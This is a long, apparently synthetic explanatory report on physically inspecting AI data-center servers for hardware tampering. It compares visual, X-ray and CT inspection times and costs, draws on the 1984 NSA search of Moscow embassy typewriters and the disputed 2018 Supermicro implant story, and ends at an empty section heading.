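# Physical inspection of AI servers for tampering: time, cost and cluster build schedules

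## Background: what inspectors look for and how inspection time is counted

Physical inspection of AI servers is the search for signs of tampering, meaning unauthorized physical changes made to equipment between its design and its use. These servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train and run large AI models, and one data center may hold tens of thousands of GPUs or more. Inspectors worry most about implants, which are hidden parts that an attacker adds to equipment to spy on it, control it or sabotage it. Unlike most software flaws, which a patch can fix, an implant stays in place until somebody finds and removes it.

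Inspection takes time, and the builders of AI data centers work to tight schedules with expensive hardware. The cost of an inspection depends on how many hours each server needs and whether it happens at a point in the schedule where a delay matters.

### From board factory to data center

A server begins as design files: a list of parts (the bill of materials), a circuit diagram, and a layout that sets the position of every part and every copper line, or trace. A board factory etches the traces and presses layers of copper and fiberglass into a bare circuit board. An assembler then solders on the chips and small components. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026) describes this process for boards in general, including electrical tests of the bare board, camera and X-ray checks after soldering, and functional tests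 once the board is in its product. A server manufacturer next fits the boards into a chassis with power supplies, cooling and network cards, and loads the firmware. A freight company carries the finished server to the data center, where technicians install it. Spare parts and repaired units later follow much of the same route.

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, point out that suppliers, board makers and integrators each control part of the supply chain and that nobody can see all of it. They expect hardware tampering mostly during design and manufacturing, and firmware tampering mostly during programming, repair and refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming makes it harder to notice.

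*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020), an article prompted by a disputed press report of implants in server boards, uses "seeding" for changes during manufacture and "interdiction" for changes to devices in transit from maker to customer. Seeding requires detailed knowledge of how the target company operates, but it can reach a great many units without attracting notice. Interdiction requires only access to a shipment. However, the attacker has to open and close a finished machine, which may leave scratched screws, a disturbed seal or solder that does not match the solder around it.

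Boards are easier than chips to alter after manufacture. *FPIC* (Jessurun, Dizon-Paradis et al., 2022), a paper that introduces a collection of labeled board photographs, explains that researchers generally assume a chip is vulnerable only while a factory is making it, because a finished chip is so hard to edit. Its examples of changes to assembled boards are the "modchips" that hobbyists solder into game consoles and the implants in a US National Security Agency catalog.

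The factory's electrical tests catch little of this tampering. A probe test finds an implant only if the implant changes the electrical values at the points the probe touches, and a functional test finds it only if it changes a function that the test covers. Mehta and colleagues make both points, and add that tests on the bare board happen too early to catch anything an assembler solders on later. A competent attacker designs an implant to have no effect that routine tests would detect, so inspectors have to look at the hardware itself.

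### Three ways of looking

The simplest method is visual inspection with the cover off. A technician, perhaps using a magnifier or a camera on a stand, checks for parts that do not belong, missing parts, odd labels and signs of rework. Factories do the same job with automated optical inspection (AOI), in which machines photograph circuit boards and compare them with the expected layout. Visual inspection is cheap and fast, and it covers everything on the visible surface. It cannot show what is under a chip, behind a heat sink or between the layers of the board, and in a dense server metal covers much of the board.

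Inspectors have a lot to check even on a board's visible surface. One board that Jessurun and colleagues photographed and labeled has roughly 1,500 surface-mounted components and 4,000 pieces of text. If a person or program wrongly flagged 1% of those components, the inspector would have 15 false alarms to clear. For similar reasons, Mehta and colleagues judge manual inspection slow and prone to error. They add that it is hard to capture anything smaller than a board's printed text with an ordinary camera, while a microscope has to take many small pictures that software then stitches together, sometimes badly.

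A radiograph reaches below the surface. It is a single flat X-ray image, in which everything along the beam is superimposed. A source sends X-rays through the object to a detector on the far side, and less radiation arrives behind thick or dense material. The attenuation law gives the amount:

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity of the beam before it enters the material, I is the intensity when it leaves, and x is the thickness of the material. The coefficient μ measures how strongly the material absorbs or scatters X-rays of a given energy; it is high for copper and lead and low for plastic. Each millimeter of the same material removes the same fraction of the radiation that reaches it. If one millimeter lets half the beam through, two millimeters let through a quarter and three let through an eighth.

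When the beam crosses several materials, the detector records only the sum of their μx values. A radiograph therefore cannot show whether a part sits on top of the board, underneath it or inside it. A small implant directly behind a large chip adds only a faint shadow to the chip's strong one.

Metal in the X-ray beam makes silicon even harder to see. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 10,000 photons are headed for one pixel of the detector and a sliver of silicon removes 5% of them, or 500. Photon counts fluctuate at random by about the square root of their number, here 100, so the silicon's shadow stands out clearly. If a metal plate lets through only one photon in twenty, the silicon removes 25 of the remaining 500 and the random fluctuation is about 22, so the shadow barely stands out from the noise. An operator can expose the image 20 times as long or take the plate off, but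 both take time. Higher-energy X-rays pass through the metal more easily but also make the silicon's shadow fainter.

X-ray can be used on assembled boards, and Srinivasan and colleagues list it among the checks that follow soldering. Reading out all the wiring inside a fully populated board is harder. Jessurun and colleagues write that X-ray analysis developed for bare boards cannot be applied to assembled ones, because the mounted components cause artifacts (false structures in the image). That is too strong as a general rule, but it is a fair warning about reading out all the wiring.

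A CT (computed tomography) scan avoids the superposition. The machine takes radiographs from many angles, and a computer calculates μ at each point from them to produce a three-dimensional image. An inspector can then examine the board layer by layer for buried parts or connections that are not in the design. CT works poorly on flat objects because a beam that enters through the edge of a board has to cross its whole width, so laboratories sometimes use laminography, a variant of CT for flat samples.

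CT has other weaknesses, several of which Mehta and colleagues list. Artifacts appear where dense material meets light material, which happens nearly everywhere on a server board. The image shows only density, not color or lettering, so it cannot identify a component by itself. The machines are expensive and need a lot of maintenance, and one sample can produce hundreds of gigabytes of data.

The inspection methods differ most in how long they take. Mehta and colleagues estimate that one camera image takes roughly seconds, one microscope image minutes and one three-dimensional X-ray (CT) image hours; more exact figures exist for specific factory machines. Thummala and colleagues report that high-assurance examination takes days to weeks per device, so companies apply it only to small samples. Their figure covers CT together with dissolving a chip's package and stripping the chip layer by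 layer, so teardown and expert analysis probably account for much of the gap between hours per CT image and days to weeks per device.

Inspectors cannot verify what a part does from any of these images. A chip with the right outline and label may contain different circuits, with details far too small for a board-level CT scan to show. Srinivasan and colleagues mention an attack in which someone alters the cross-section of a trace so that it wears out early, a change that may be undetectable on inspection.

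Cameras and X-ray machines cannot detect altered firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 talk from the security firm Eclypsium, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the startup check on Nvidia's BlueField-3, a networking processor of a type common in AI data centers. They planted their own startup code and showed how to attack the host server's memory from there.

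### Why a comparison needs a reference image

An inspector who finds a small gray component next to a memory chip has to decide whether it belongs there. Few people could tell from general knowledge, and nobody could do so for 1,500 components in a reasonable time. Inspectors therefore compare a new image of the hardware with a reference image, which is a picture or X-ray of a unit believed to be unaltered (a "golden sample" in the technical literature). Software aligns the two images, extracts features such as shape, position and lettering, and marks the differences. Jessurun and colleagues call this kind of comparison the most popular form of automated optical inspection (AOI) because it is cheap and accurate and works at scale.

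A difference between pictures may be harmless, since lighting varies and manufacturers switch capacitor suppliers in the middle of a production run. Someone has to investigate each difference, which takes labor-hours even when the inspection machine is fast.

Who has the reference also matters. Mehta and colleagues distinguish manufacturers, who have the design files, the bill of materials and often a known-good board, from end users, who may have only the unit itself. A company that buys AI servers is normally an end user, unless its contract requires the supplier to provide images or design data.

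Without a known-good unit, an inspector can look for violations of design rules and industry standards, or rebuild a parts list from photographs and check whether the circuit makes sense. Software for this needs many labeled examples, which are scarce. The collection that Jessurun and colleagues published, which they describe as the largest of its kind, covers 93 boards. Design files are a better substitute for a known-good unit. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) uses them to compute the electrical signature a genuine board should have, then measures the suspect board against it. Thummala and colleagues warn that without any trusted baseline, interpreting an image becomes subjective and error-prone.

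If an attacker seeded the same implant into every board of a production run, a reference image from that run also contains the implant, and comparing boards against it shows no difference. Comparing units with one another therefore works against interdiction, which affects only some machines. To detect seeding, inspectors need a reference from outside the factory, such as the designer's layout files, and even that fails if the attacker changed the files.

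### Counting stations and days

Planners of an inspection line count time in two units. A station-hour is one inspection station, such as an X-ray machine or a bench with a camera, working for one hour. A labor-hour is one person working for one hour. The two totals can differ a good deal because a CT machine may scan overnight unattended, and an analyst may spend a day on images that took an hour to record.

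The number of stations follows from a short formula:

stations needed = units × share inspected × station-hours per unit ÷ (days × productive hours per day)

A buyer who inspects half of 1,000 servers, at 2 station-hours each, needs 1,000 station-hours. If the line has 25 days and each station does 20 productive hours a day, one station supplies 500 station-hours, so the buyer needs two stations. Productive hours stay below 24 because of loading, calibration, repairs and repeat scans. The time a real GPU server needs is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how much metal a technician has to remove first.

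Inspecting a smaller share of the servers is the easiest way to reduce inspection time, but it lowers the chance of detecting tampering. If an attacker altered one server, a random 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. If the attacker altered ten servers in a large batch, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sampling is therefore much better suited to seeding, which reaches many units, than to interdiction of a chosen few. These figures equal detection rates only if inspectors recognize the change in every altered server they examine, which is an optimistic assumption.

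Enough stations on average still leaves the question of delay, and here planners have to keep latency and throughput apart. Latency is the time one unit spends in inspection from arrival to release. Throughput is the number of units that the line releases per day. Imagine 50 servers arriving every day for 30 days, and a line that keeps each one for three days but releases 50 a day. The first servers come out three days late. So do the last ones, because after the initial wait the flow out equals the flow in. The delay happens once, whether deliveries last a month or a year. (The line does hold 150 servers at any moment, so it needs space for them and a guard.)

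If the line releases only 40 servers a day, the queue grows by ten a day and reaches 300 after 30 days. Clearing it takes another seven and a half days, on top of the latency. After 100 days of deliveries, the queue would reach 1,000 servers and take 25 days to clear. Adding stations fixes this, but it doesn't reduce latency unless several stations can work on the same server at once.

Whether late servers delay a data center depends on the rest of the project. The critical path is the chain of steps in which any delay postpones the finish, and slack is the time a step can run late without postponing it. Suppose the power and cooling work takes 60 days, while delivering, installing and testing the servers takes 50, and both start on the same day. The servers then have ten days of slack. An inspection that adds three days does not delay the cluster, but one that adds twelve days delays it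 by two and puts the servers on the critical path. If everything else is ready before the servers, they have no slack, and each added day of inspection leaves finished buildings and installed power idle for another day.

Buyers can try to avoid this by inspecting the servers earlier, at the assembler's plant, while the building is still under construction. But interdiction happens on the last leg of the trip, which then comes after the inspection, so buyers also have to protect the shipment or check the servers again on arrival.

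## The 1984 search of the US embassy's equipment in Moscow

In 1984 the National Security Agency (NSA) replaced almost every electronic device in the US embassy in Moscow and took the old ones back to the US to X-ray them for Soviet implants. For this operation, code-named Project GUNMAN, the NSA inspected ten tons of replacement equipment before shipping it and guarded it on the way. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), which is based on NSA files and interviews with people who did the work, gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the labor.

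The project began after NSA learned in August 1983 that a friendly government had found a bug in its own embassy's equipment. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* identifies the government as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. NSA analysts who examined the bug judged that people without technical training could install it quickly. They also thought that only the best-trained technicians would normally find such a bug by taking equipment apart and looking at it. Making the parts must have required a large industrial base, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets had built more than one bug. President Reagan approved the search in February 1984.

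### Making references before shipment

Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at NSA, gave his staff 100 days to replace the embassy's equipment. The embassy had no central inventory. Trusted employees there helped NSA get diagrams, but the diagrams often did not match the equipment suppliers had delivered. A data center owner who uses design files as a reference could have the same problem.

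NSA bought about 40% of the replacements and found the rest in its own stock and elsewhere. Staff spent about two months preparing them in four trailers. They checked that each item worked in the first trailer, then X-rayed it, took it apart and recorded any oddities in a "standards library" in the second. They used the third for special procedures and the fourth for storage. NSA planned to bring the equipment back from Moscow periodically and compare it with the library, so it made its reference images while it still had full control of each unit. Those references could reveal later interference, but not an implant that was already inside a machine when NSA bought it.

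The two months took up more than half of Deeley's 100 days, although they also covered testing and packing. Maneki does not say how many hours the X-ray work alone took or how many people did it.

NSA also protected the shipment. Staff coated some components with a material that would show tampering, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that they believed the Soviets could not copy. The staples and seals on the crates had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door. As far as NSA could tell, nobody interfered with the equipment on the way to or from Moscow.

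### Two months without a find

The equipment left the United States in May 1984 and reached Moscow in stages. The Soviets switched off the embassy's elevator after the first day, and staff carried by hand most of the roughly 10 tons going in and 11 tons coming out.

Back at NSA, technicians examined each returned item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-rays with known standards for that item. They used a portable X-ray machine little bigger than a shoebox, pointed at the floor, with a sheet of film under the object. According to Crypto Museum, they removed every circuit board from the embassy's cipher machines and X-rayed the boards one by one. About 25 people worked on the inspection six days a week. The head of the division limited the size of the team because he thought people who got in each other's way would miss things.

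The technicians began with the cipher machines and other communications equipment, where they expected to find a bug. An internal NSA history of the agency's Cold War years describes them working around the clock for two months and finding nothing. They then turned to the typewriters.

All the implants that NSA eventually found were in typewriters, which it had nearly left in Moscow. The embassy used about 250 IBM Selectrics, electric machines that print with a rotating ball, but IBM's factory could spare only 50 replacements. NSA put these in the most sensitive offices. The replacements were the last items packed, and the official in charge of the swap later admitted, "I would have shipped without them without a wink".

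On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He had already taken a typewriter apart to work out where a bug could fit, which let him take fewer and clearer X-rays. After seeing the coil, he X-rayed the whole machine and found dense circuitry near the keyboard. His colleagues argued the next morning about whether it was a bug, since some typewriters had electronic memory that might explain the extra circuits. They decided it was a bug because the circuits were inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine.

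Soviet technicians had replaced the bar, originally a plain structural part, with a hollow copy. Sensors inside it detected the movement of small magnets in the typing mechanism, and a radio transmitter sent out the text in short bursts. The copy looked like one solid piece from the outside, and Crypto Museum believes even a trained IBM service engineer could not have told it from the original.

The first shipment contained 44 typewriters, and Maneki reports that six had implants. NSA-trained inspectors then found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. The Cold War history also gives a total of 16 but puts ten in the first shipment. Maneki's count is probably better, since she draws on NSA's technical reports from 1984 and 1985.

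Whether the first lot had six implants or ten, NSA did well to start with the typewriters in sensitive offices. Six of 44 is 14%, while seven of the roughly 206 left in Moscow is about 3%, and the gap is wider if the first lot had ten. The Soviets seem to have chosen their targets too. The Cold War history suggests that they could recognize typewriters meant for sensitive work by NSA-approved modifications that reduced stray signals. A buyer who inspects only some servers may therefore do better by choosing those intended for the most sensitive uses than by sampling at random, provided that an attacker could also tell which ones they were.

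### Film and tired readers

The technicians had used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film, and one analyst recalled in an interview two decades later that Polaroid made only about 3,000 sheets a year. His figure presumably refers to one type of film. An earlier edition of NSA's *Learning from the Enemy* quotes him saying that he had been discouraging wide use of X-rays because film was so hard to get. "Thank goodness Mike ignored my advice", he added, since there was no other way to see the bug.

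Maneki reports that the man who found the bug credited luck, because he had been reading X-rays for long hours every day and could well have missed it. His account is direct testimony about reader fatigue, the decline in attention over a long run of similar images. But it is one person's memory, and NSA published no test of how often its readers missed something.

The number of implants gave the team some protection against a tired reader's mistakes. If a reader had a 50% chance of missing each bugged machine, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all six in the first lot would be 0.5⁶, or about 2%, compared with 50% if only one machine had been bugged. Real misses are less independent, because a reader who does not know what to look for may overlook the same thing six times. An attacker who alters only one server gives inspectors a single chance to notice the tampering.

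### Why the 1978 check missed the implants

A technician had already examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found nothing. He assumed that any modification would need power from the typewriter's electrical supply, so he X-rayed only the start capacitor, the switch and the motor. According to NSA, he missed the implants because those used at that time ran on batteries and left the power parts unchanged.

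That explanation is incomplete. By Maneki's own delivery dates, three battery-powered implants had reached Moscow by April 1977, but a typewriter with a mains-powered implant was shipped there in November 1977. The technician may not have X-rayed that machine, or its power switch may have looked normal, since only some of the implants came with a modified switch.

An extra coil in the power switch revealed the bug in the typewriter that NSA opened in July 1984. The technician of 1978 would probably have seen the coil if he had used his shortcut on that typewriter. But the shortcut assumed one design, and the Soviets used five versions of the implant between 1976 and 1984. X-raying only part of a server relies on the same kind of assumption. That may be reasonable if the rest of the server is hard to reach, but a clean result then applies only to the areas in the image.

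Radio searches by US teams also failed to find the implants. Much of the teams' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not catch such short transmissions. The Soviets could switch the implants off remotely when a search team was in the building, and they hid the signals on frequencies next to those of television stations. Physical inspection could work even when an implant was off.

### Estimating labor-hours per kilogram

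The published histories give no total for the hours spent, so any figure has to rest on assumptions. Taking 25 people, two months of six-day weeks (52 working days) and a guess of 10 hours a day:

25 people × 52 days × 10 hours = 13,000 labor-hours

If the 11 tons are US short tons, or about 10,000 kg, the search took about 1.3 labor-hours per kilogram. This figure covers opening, visually inspecting and X-raying the equipment, developing the film and comparing images. It excludes preparing the replacements, the work in Moscow and the later study of the implants.

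| Assumption | Where it comes from | Labor-hours per kg if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 people worked full time on the search | Maneki gives about 25 people | 0.65 if they spent half their time on other work |
| The search took 52 working days | Two months without a find in the NSA Cold War history; six-day weeks in Maneki | 1.0 if it took 40 days |
| Each person worked 10 hours a day | A guess | 3.1 if 25 people were on duty at every hour of the day |
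| The team had searched all 10,000 kg by 23 July | A guess; some accounts also count bags of sensitive trash in the 11 tons | 2.6 if it had searched only half |

If the last two assumptions are both wrong in the way the table describes, the figure rises to about 6. The search took on the order of one labor-hour per kilogram, but the true number could be anywhere from half an hour to six hours. As another rough measure, if technicians used all 10,000 sheets of film on the returned equipment, they used one sheet per kilogram and spent a little over an hour on each, including all the handling.

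Installing an implant took much less time than finding one. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour, and Crypto Museum puts the whole job, including unpacking and repacking the typewriter, at less than an hour. At half an hour each, the six implants in the first lot would have taken about three hours to install, while NSA needed roughly 13,000 hours to find the first one. This comparison leaves out the work of designing and building the implants, which must have been considerable. But once the Soviets had done that work, altering each additional typewriter took little extra work, while NSA had to search everything because it did not know which machines to suspect.

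### Applying the figures to servers

At the GUNMAN rate, a 100 kg server would need about 130 labor-hours, and 1,000 servers would need 130,000, or roughly 65 people working for a year. No one building a data center on a tight schedule would accept that. The rate is probably far too high for servers, however, because NSA was searching a mix of teletypes, printers, computers, copiers and cipher machines, with few copies of many of them. A data center receives thousands of nearly identical units, so technicians can learn the design once and software can compare every later image with the same references.

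Digital imaging has also largely replaced film in this kind of work, and modern factory machines take images much faster than technicians could expose and dry film in a trailer. Other supplies could still run short. Opening a liquid-cooled server may use up seals and the thermal material between chips and cooling plates, and a buyer inspecting thousands of servers in a few weeks could need more of these than a supplier keeps in stock.

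The typewriter implants sat inside an aluminum bar, which was easier to X-ray through than the copper cooling plates directly over the parts of a GPU server's board that most need inspecting. Aluminum blocks far less of an X-ray beam than the same thickness of copper. Crypto Museum describes the Soviet device as fairly large, with batteries or a power connection, a row of sensors and a transmitter. An implant that drew power from a server board and sent data over the server's own connections could be much smaller.

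Reader fatigue remains a problem even with software, because someone still has to decide whether each flagged difference is harmless. For example, several engineers had to debate whether the typewriter had a memory, even though the X-ray was clear. Planners can rotate readers or have two people check each image, but both add labor-hours.

In the longer term, the US government focused more on protecting equipment before it reached its destination. The bugged typewriters had probably passed through Soviet customs, where Soviet intelligence could tamper with them. Some had traveled with ordinary office furniture, without tamper-evident packaging. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and package all the equipment it sent overseas that would handle unencrypted text.

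## The 2018 Supermicro allegation and the laboratory study of a single board

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards that contractors in China built for Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and by 2021 nobody had shown such a chip in public. Even so, the dispute led people to ask how much work it takes to show that one circuit board has nothing extra on it.

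### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg's reporters relied on 17 people, nearly all anonymous. According to Meyer (2018), in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, the 17 included six current and former senior national security officials, two people inside Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) and three Apple insiders. They said the Chinese military had added the chips during manufacture and disguised them as signal conditioning couplers, which are common motherboard parts. Security testers supposedly found the first ones in 2015, while checking the servers of Elemental, a video-compression firm that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg described "a tiny microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice" (quoted in EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro*, 2018).

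Mehta and colleagues retell the story in more technical detail and treat it as fact, although nobody has established that it is true. In their account, the chips connected to the baseboard management controller, a separate small processor through which administrators control a server remotely, and could make the server contact outside computers and accept new code. Attackers supposedly bribed or threatened plant managers into adding the chips to the board design. Amazon's security team is said to have found a second kind of chip in Beijing, thin enough to fit between the board's fiberglass layers.

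### The denials and the outside review

The companies denied the allegation in unusual detail. Apple (2018) said that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. Bloomberg had reported that one Apple business used 7,000 Supermicro servers, but Apple put the number at about 2,000. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory.

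AWS's chief information security officer responded for Amazon in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*. He wrote that Amazon had commissioned a single outside security assessment of Elemental before buying it, and that the assessors reported no modified chips. He also denied that Amazon had found any in Beijing. All three companies had an interest in denying the story, but a leaked report or a single altered board would have disproved such definite denials.

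Supermicro commissioned a review in October and announced the result on 11 December in a letter to customers (Supermicro, 2018). The company said that an outside investigations firm had tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type that Bloomberg had pictured, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards. After "thorough examination and a range of functional tests", the firm found no malicious hardware.

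Supermicro did not publish the report or the firm's name (Fortune, 2018). Menn (2018), in the Reuters report *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cites a person familiar with the work who identified the firm as Nardello & Co. This person said Nardello also examined software and design files and found no unauthorized parts or outgoing signals. Customers could ask for more detail.

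The review is good evidence against a widespread implant on those types of board, but weaker evidence against a selective one. Supermicro did not say how many boards Nardello tested. If attackers had altered one board in a hundred, a sample of 30 would have had only a 26% chance of including an altered board, and Nardello would have needed about 300 boards for a 95% chance. Menn's source also speaks of "versions" sold to Apple and Amazon, which could mean boards of the same model rather than the machines the companies had used.

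The letter does not say whether Nardello X-rayed anything either. An examiner with only a camera and functional tests could have found an extra part on the board's surface, but probably not a chip between its layers.

Supermicro added that its staff inspect boards at its contractors' plants and that it tests each board repeatedly against its design. These checks would catch an added part if the reference design came from Supermicro's own engineers, but not if a plant manager had altered the file that the inspection machines used, which is roughly what the story alleged.

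### What remains disputed

Bloomberg never retracted the story, and in February 2021 it published a longer one by the same reporters about a wider history of suspected tampering. According to Data Center Dynamics, the new story claimed that in 2010 the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of secret chips on Supermicro boards, and that something similar happened at Intel in 2014. Supermicro (2021) quotes the NSA as saying that it could not confirm the events. Supermicro also said that an Intel employee had once raised a question that the company could not verify.

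Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, points out that Bloomberg's new article did not try to support the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon. He thinks some kind of espionage may have happened, but the outcome of the alleged government investigations is unclear, and he asks why no chip had been found in two years.

The best reason to doubt the allegation is that nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, somebody would already have published a photo of one. He added that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. The argument about photos works well against Bloomberg's account, in which almost 30 companies had altered boards, because many people could have photographed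 one. It is much weaker against a smaller incident in which a government quietly took away a handful of altered servers. The 2018 story is probably wrong in its main claims, but nobody outside the governments and companies involved can rule out a smaller incident.

### Photographs and the parts list

River Loop Security (2018), a company that sells hardware security assessments, examined Supermicro boards to check Bloomberg's claims and found no suspicious chips. It did not have Supermicro's circuit diagrams, so its account is a good guide to what an ordinary buyer would face.

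The team first took the servers apart completely and removed the metal shields from the boards. It made high-definition scans, looked up any documentation that existed for each chip, and traced the copper lines by eye and with electrical probes to work out which parts belonged together. It looked for connections with no obvious purpose, such as a component that joins an external serial bus to the storage controller.

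The researchers also had to account for many harmless oddities. Manufacturers substitute parts, and they leave positions on a board empty because one design serves several products. An attacker could exploit both habits. For example, a chip in a position that is empty on other units looks like an optional feature.

River Loop does not say how long this took, only that it is "time intensive" and needs experts. If an analyst without a reference needed five minutes per component, which is a guess, a board with 1,500 components, like the one that Jessurun and colleagues labeled, would take 125 labor-hours. With a trusted parts list and layout, software could match most components and leave perhaps 15 for a person to check. At 20 minutes each, also a guess, that would take five hours.

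An extra chip of the kind Bloomberg described would show up in this comparison if the parts list came from the designer. Without the designer's list, an analyst could easily mistake the chip for an ordinary coupler.

Data sheets are a poor substitute. *SoK*, a 2025 review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of attacks on circuit boards, explains that data sheets rarely specify a chip's surface texture or markings in enough detail, and that they allow wide tolerances for package size and pin spacing.

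River Loop also repeats a story from an internet forum about a credit card company that weighed every incoming device and found that this was not enough. The story is hearsay, but the result is plausible because ordinary differences in solder and parts between boards could easily outweigh a chip the size of a grain of rice.

### Radiographs

Taking a radiograph of a small area is quick. In *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool*, Esch, Desimone and Lakis (2016) of Los Alamos National Laboratory tested whether arms-control inspectors could use X-rays to check equipment without dismantling it. They set a 12-pound, battery-powered X-ray source two feet from a dental detector with 20-micrometer pixels. The best images took 40 to 50 pulses, and the source can fire 25 pulses a second, so each exposure could have taken about two seconds. But a dental detector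 covers only a small part of a server board, so an operator would need to image the board from dozens of positions or use a larger detector.

The researchers X-rayed one board, added a wire to it and X-rayed it again. The wire was visible in the second image. They proposed overlaying the two images and subtracting one from the other so that only the changes would stand out. In 1984, NSA compared X-rays with its standards library in much the same way, though by eye.

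In the same tests, the equipment could also detect copper and heavier metals down to about 20 micrometers, but silicon structures were nearly impossible to see at such high X-ray energies, though a chip's solder joints would still show. On a small computer board, the researchers could not tell which layer some of the features were on. They had also covered that board with glitter paint, which reveals tampering when its pattern changes. The flakes did not appear in the X-ray, so an inspector has to check such seals by eye.

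Esch and colleagues thought the method could confirm that metal objects in a box had not changed since the last inspection, but they doubted it could show that the box had been built to specification. NSA's standards library had the same limit.

### CT scans of whole boards

Besides separating the layers of a board, a CT scan can sometimes show what is stacked inside a chip's package. Lumafield, which makes CT scanners, demonstrated this by comparing an ordinary USB-C cable with the O.MG cable, which a researcher designed with hidden electronics for security testing. Tom's Hardware's *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics* describes an antenna in the O.MG cable's connector and a second piece of silicon hidden in the microcontroller's package. According to CyberInsider, Lumafield said the design would be hard to detect even with flat X-rays. The company has a commercial interest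 in that claim, but it makes sense for stacked chips.

The most useful scan times for whole boards come from Asadi's *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics*, a set of University of Florida lecture slides that are several years old. His group scanned a custom four-layer board and a commercial six-layer board built around a Xilinx Spartan 3 chip. The scanner covered about 5 cm at a time, so the group scanned each board in overlapping areas and joined the results with software. Each area required 1,601 projections and took an hour and a half.

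The last two rows of the table below are estimates for a 30.5 by 33 cm server board, a common size, with the same 20% overlap and time per area. The first row assumes Asadi's detector, which was about 1,000 pixels wide, judging by the window and pixel sizes. The second row assumes a detector 3,000 pixels wide, which covers nine times the area at once.

| Board | Pixel size | Areas scanned | Scan time |
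|---|---|---|---|
| Custom board, four layers (measured) | 49.2 µm | 6 | 9 hours |
| Spartan 3 board, six layers (measured) | 47.9 µm | 12 | 18 hours |
| Server board, 1,000-pixel detector (estimate) | about 49 µm | 72 | 108 hours |
| Server board, 3,000-pixel detector (estimate) | about 49 µm | 9 | 14 hours |

Both estimates are probably too low, because CT works poorly on wide, flat objects. Asadi advises letting 20% to 35% of the beam through the sample. If 30% of the beam gets through 10 cm of board, only 0.3³, or less than 3%, gets through 30 cm. At angles where the beam crosses the full 30 cm, the operator needs higher-energy X-rays or exposures about ten times as long. The detector stood only 8 or 9 cm behind the sample, so a 30 cm board would hit it while turning. Moving the detector back also weakens the beam that reaches it. Laminography avoids much of these problems.

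An inspector looking only for extra chips could work faster by scanning with larger pixels. Pixels of 50 micrometers are small enough to show the copper traces, but a chip 1 mm wide would still be ten pixels across at 100 micrometers. Doubling the pixel size lets each scan cover four times the area, so the 14 hours could fall to around four. The inspector would no longer see the fine traces and so could not spot a small change to one.

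Asadi also reports more than 100 hours of computing to produce the three-dimensional images from about 50 scans, or roughly two hours per scan, although several computers could share that work. His software then assigns each point to a material and exports the layers in a file format that board factories use, so an inspector can compare the scan directly with the designer's layout. Asadi does not report how long a person takes to examine the differences.

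At 14 hours per board, scanning one board from each of 1,000 servers would take 14,000 station-hours. To finish in 25 days with 20 productive hours a day, the buyer would need 28 scanners, or 216 if each board took 108 hours. A sample of ten servers would need one scanner at 14 hours per board and three at 108 hours. CT is therefore realistic for checking a sample for seeding, or for a closer look at a board that a quicker method has flagged.

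Scanned boards may also be less reliable afterwards. Asadi's group tested 12 flash memory chips and four programmable chips after repeated X-ray exposure. Older Intel flash chips kept their data but took increasingly long to erase, and eventually some erasures failed. A newer design from Macronix hardly changed. The older programmable chips sped up slightly, while the newer ones showed negligible change for the first four hours. Newer chips seem to tolerate X-rays better, but the test was small and its chips were much older than those in an AI server. A cautious buyer would keep CT-scanned boards out of service, which adds their price to the cost of the inspection.

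### How much confidence a clean result gives

River Loop warns that even a perfect check of one board cannot show with certainty whether the next ten thousand from the same line are clean. It argues that high assurance would require assessing each unit separately. That standard is too strict for seeding, where a random sample can provide much of the assurance as long as the examination would catch the implant.

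Nobody knows how often an examination would detect an implant. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measure how much a realistic attack disturbs a board or how well inspectors detect it, and no comprehensive study of normal variation between boards. Each research group usually reports that its method caught certain test cases, which it chose itself. If a CT scan and its analyst caught 80% of implants, they would miss one altered board in five, but no published figure shows whether the true rate is anywhere near 80%.

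Harrison, who works for Bloomberg's parent company, and his co-authors think researchers have put too much effort into detecting tampering. They argue that designers should first make most board-level tampering useless. If two chips authenticate each other and encrypt what they exchange, an implant on the wire between them cannot read the data or change it unnoticed, whatever its size or location. If the management controller checks the signature on its code, it rejects code that an implant has altered. They reviewed more than fifty attacks on boards and concluded that good design could have prevented most of them.

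This would reduce how much a buyer has to inspect but would not remove the need for inspection. Analog circuits and simple switches cannot use cryptography, and the digital protections can have flaws, as Lyakhov and Michael showed by bypassing the startup check on Nvidia's BlueField-3. A buyer also depends on the manufacturer to build in these protections.

### Measuring a board without taking an image

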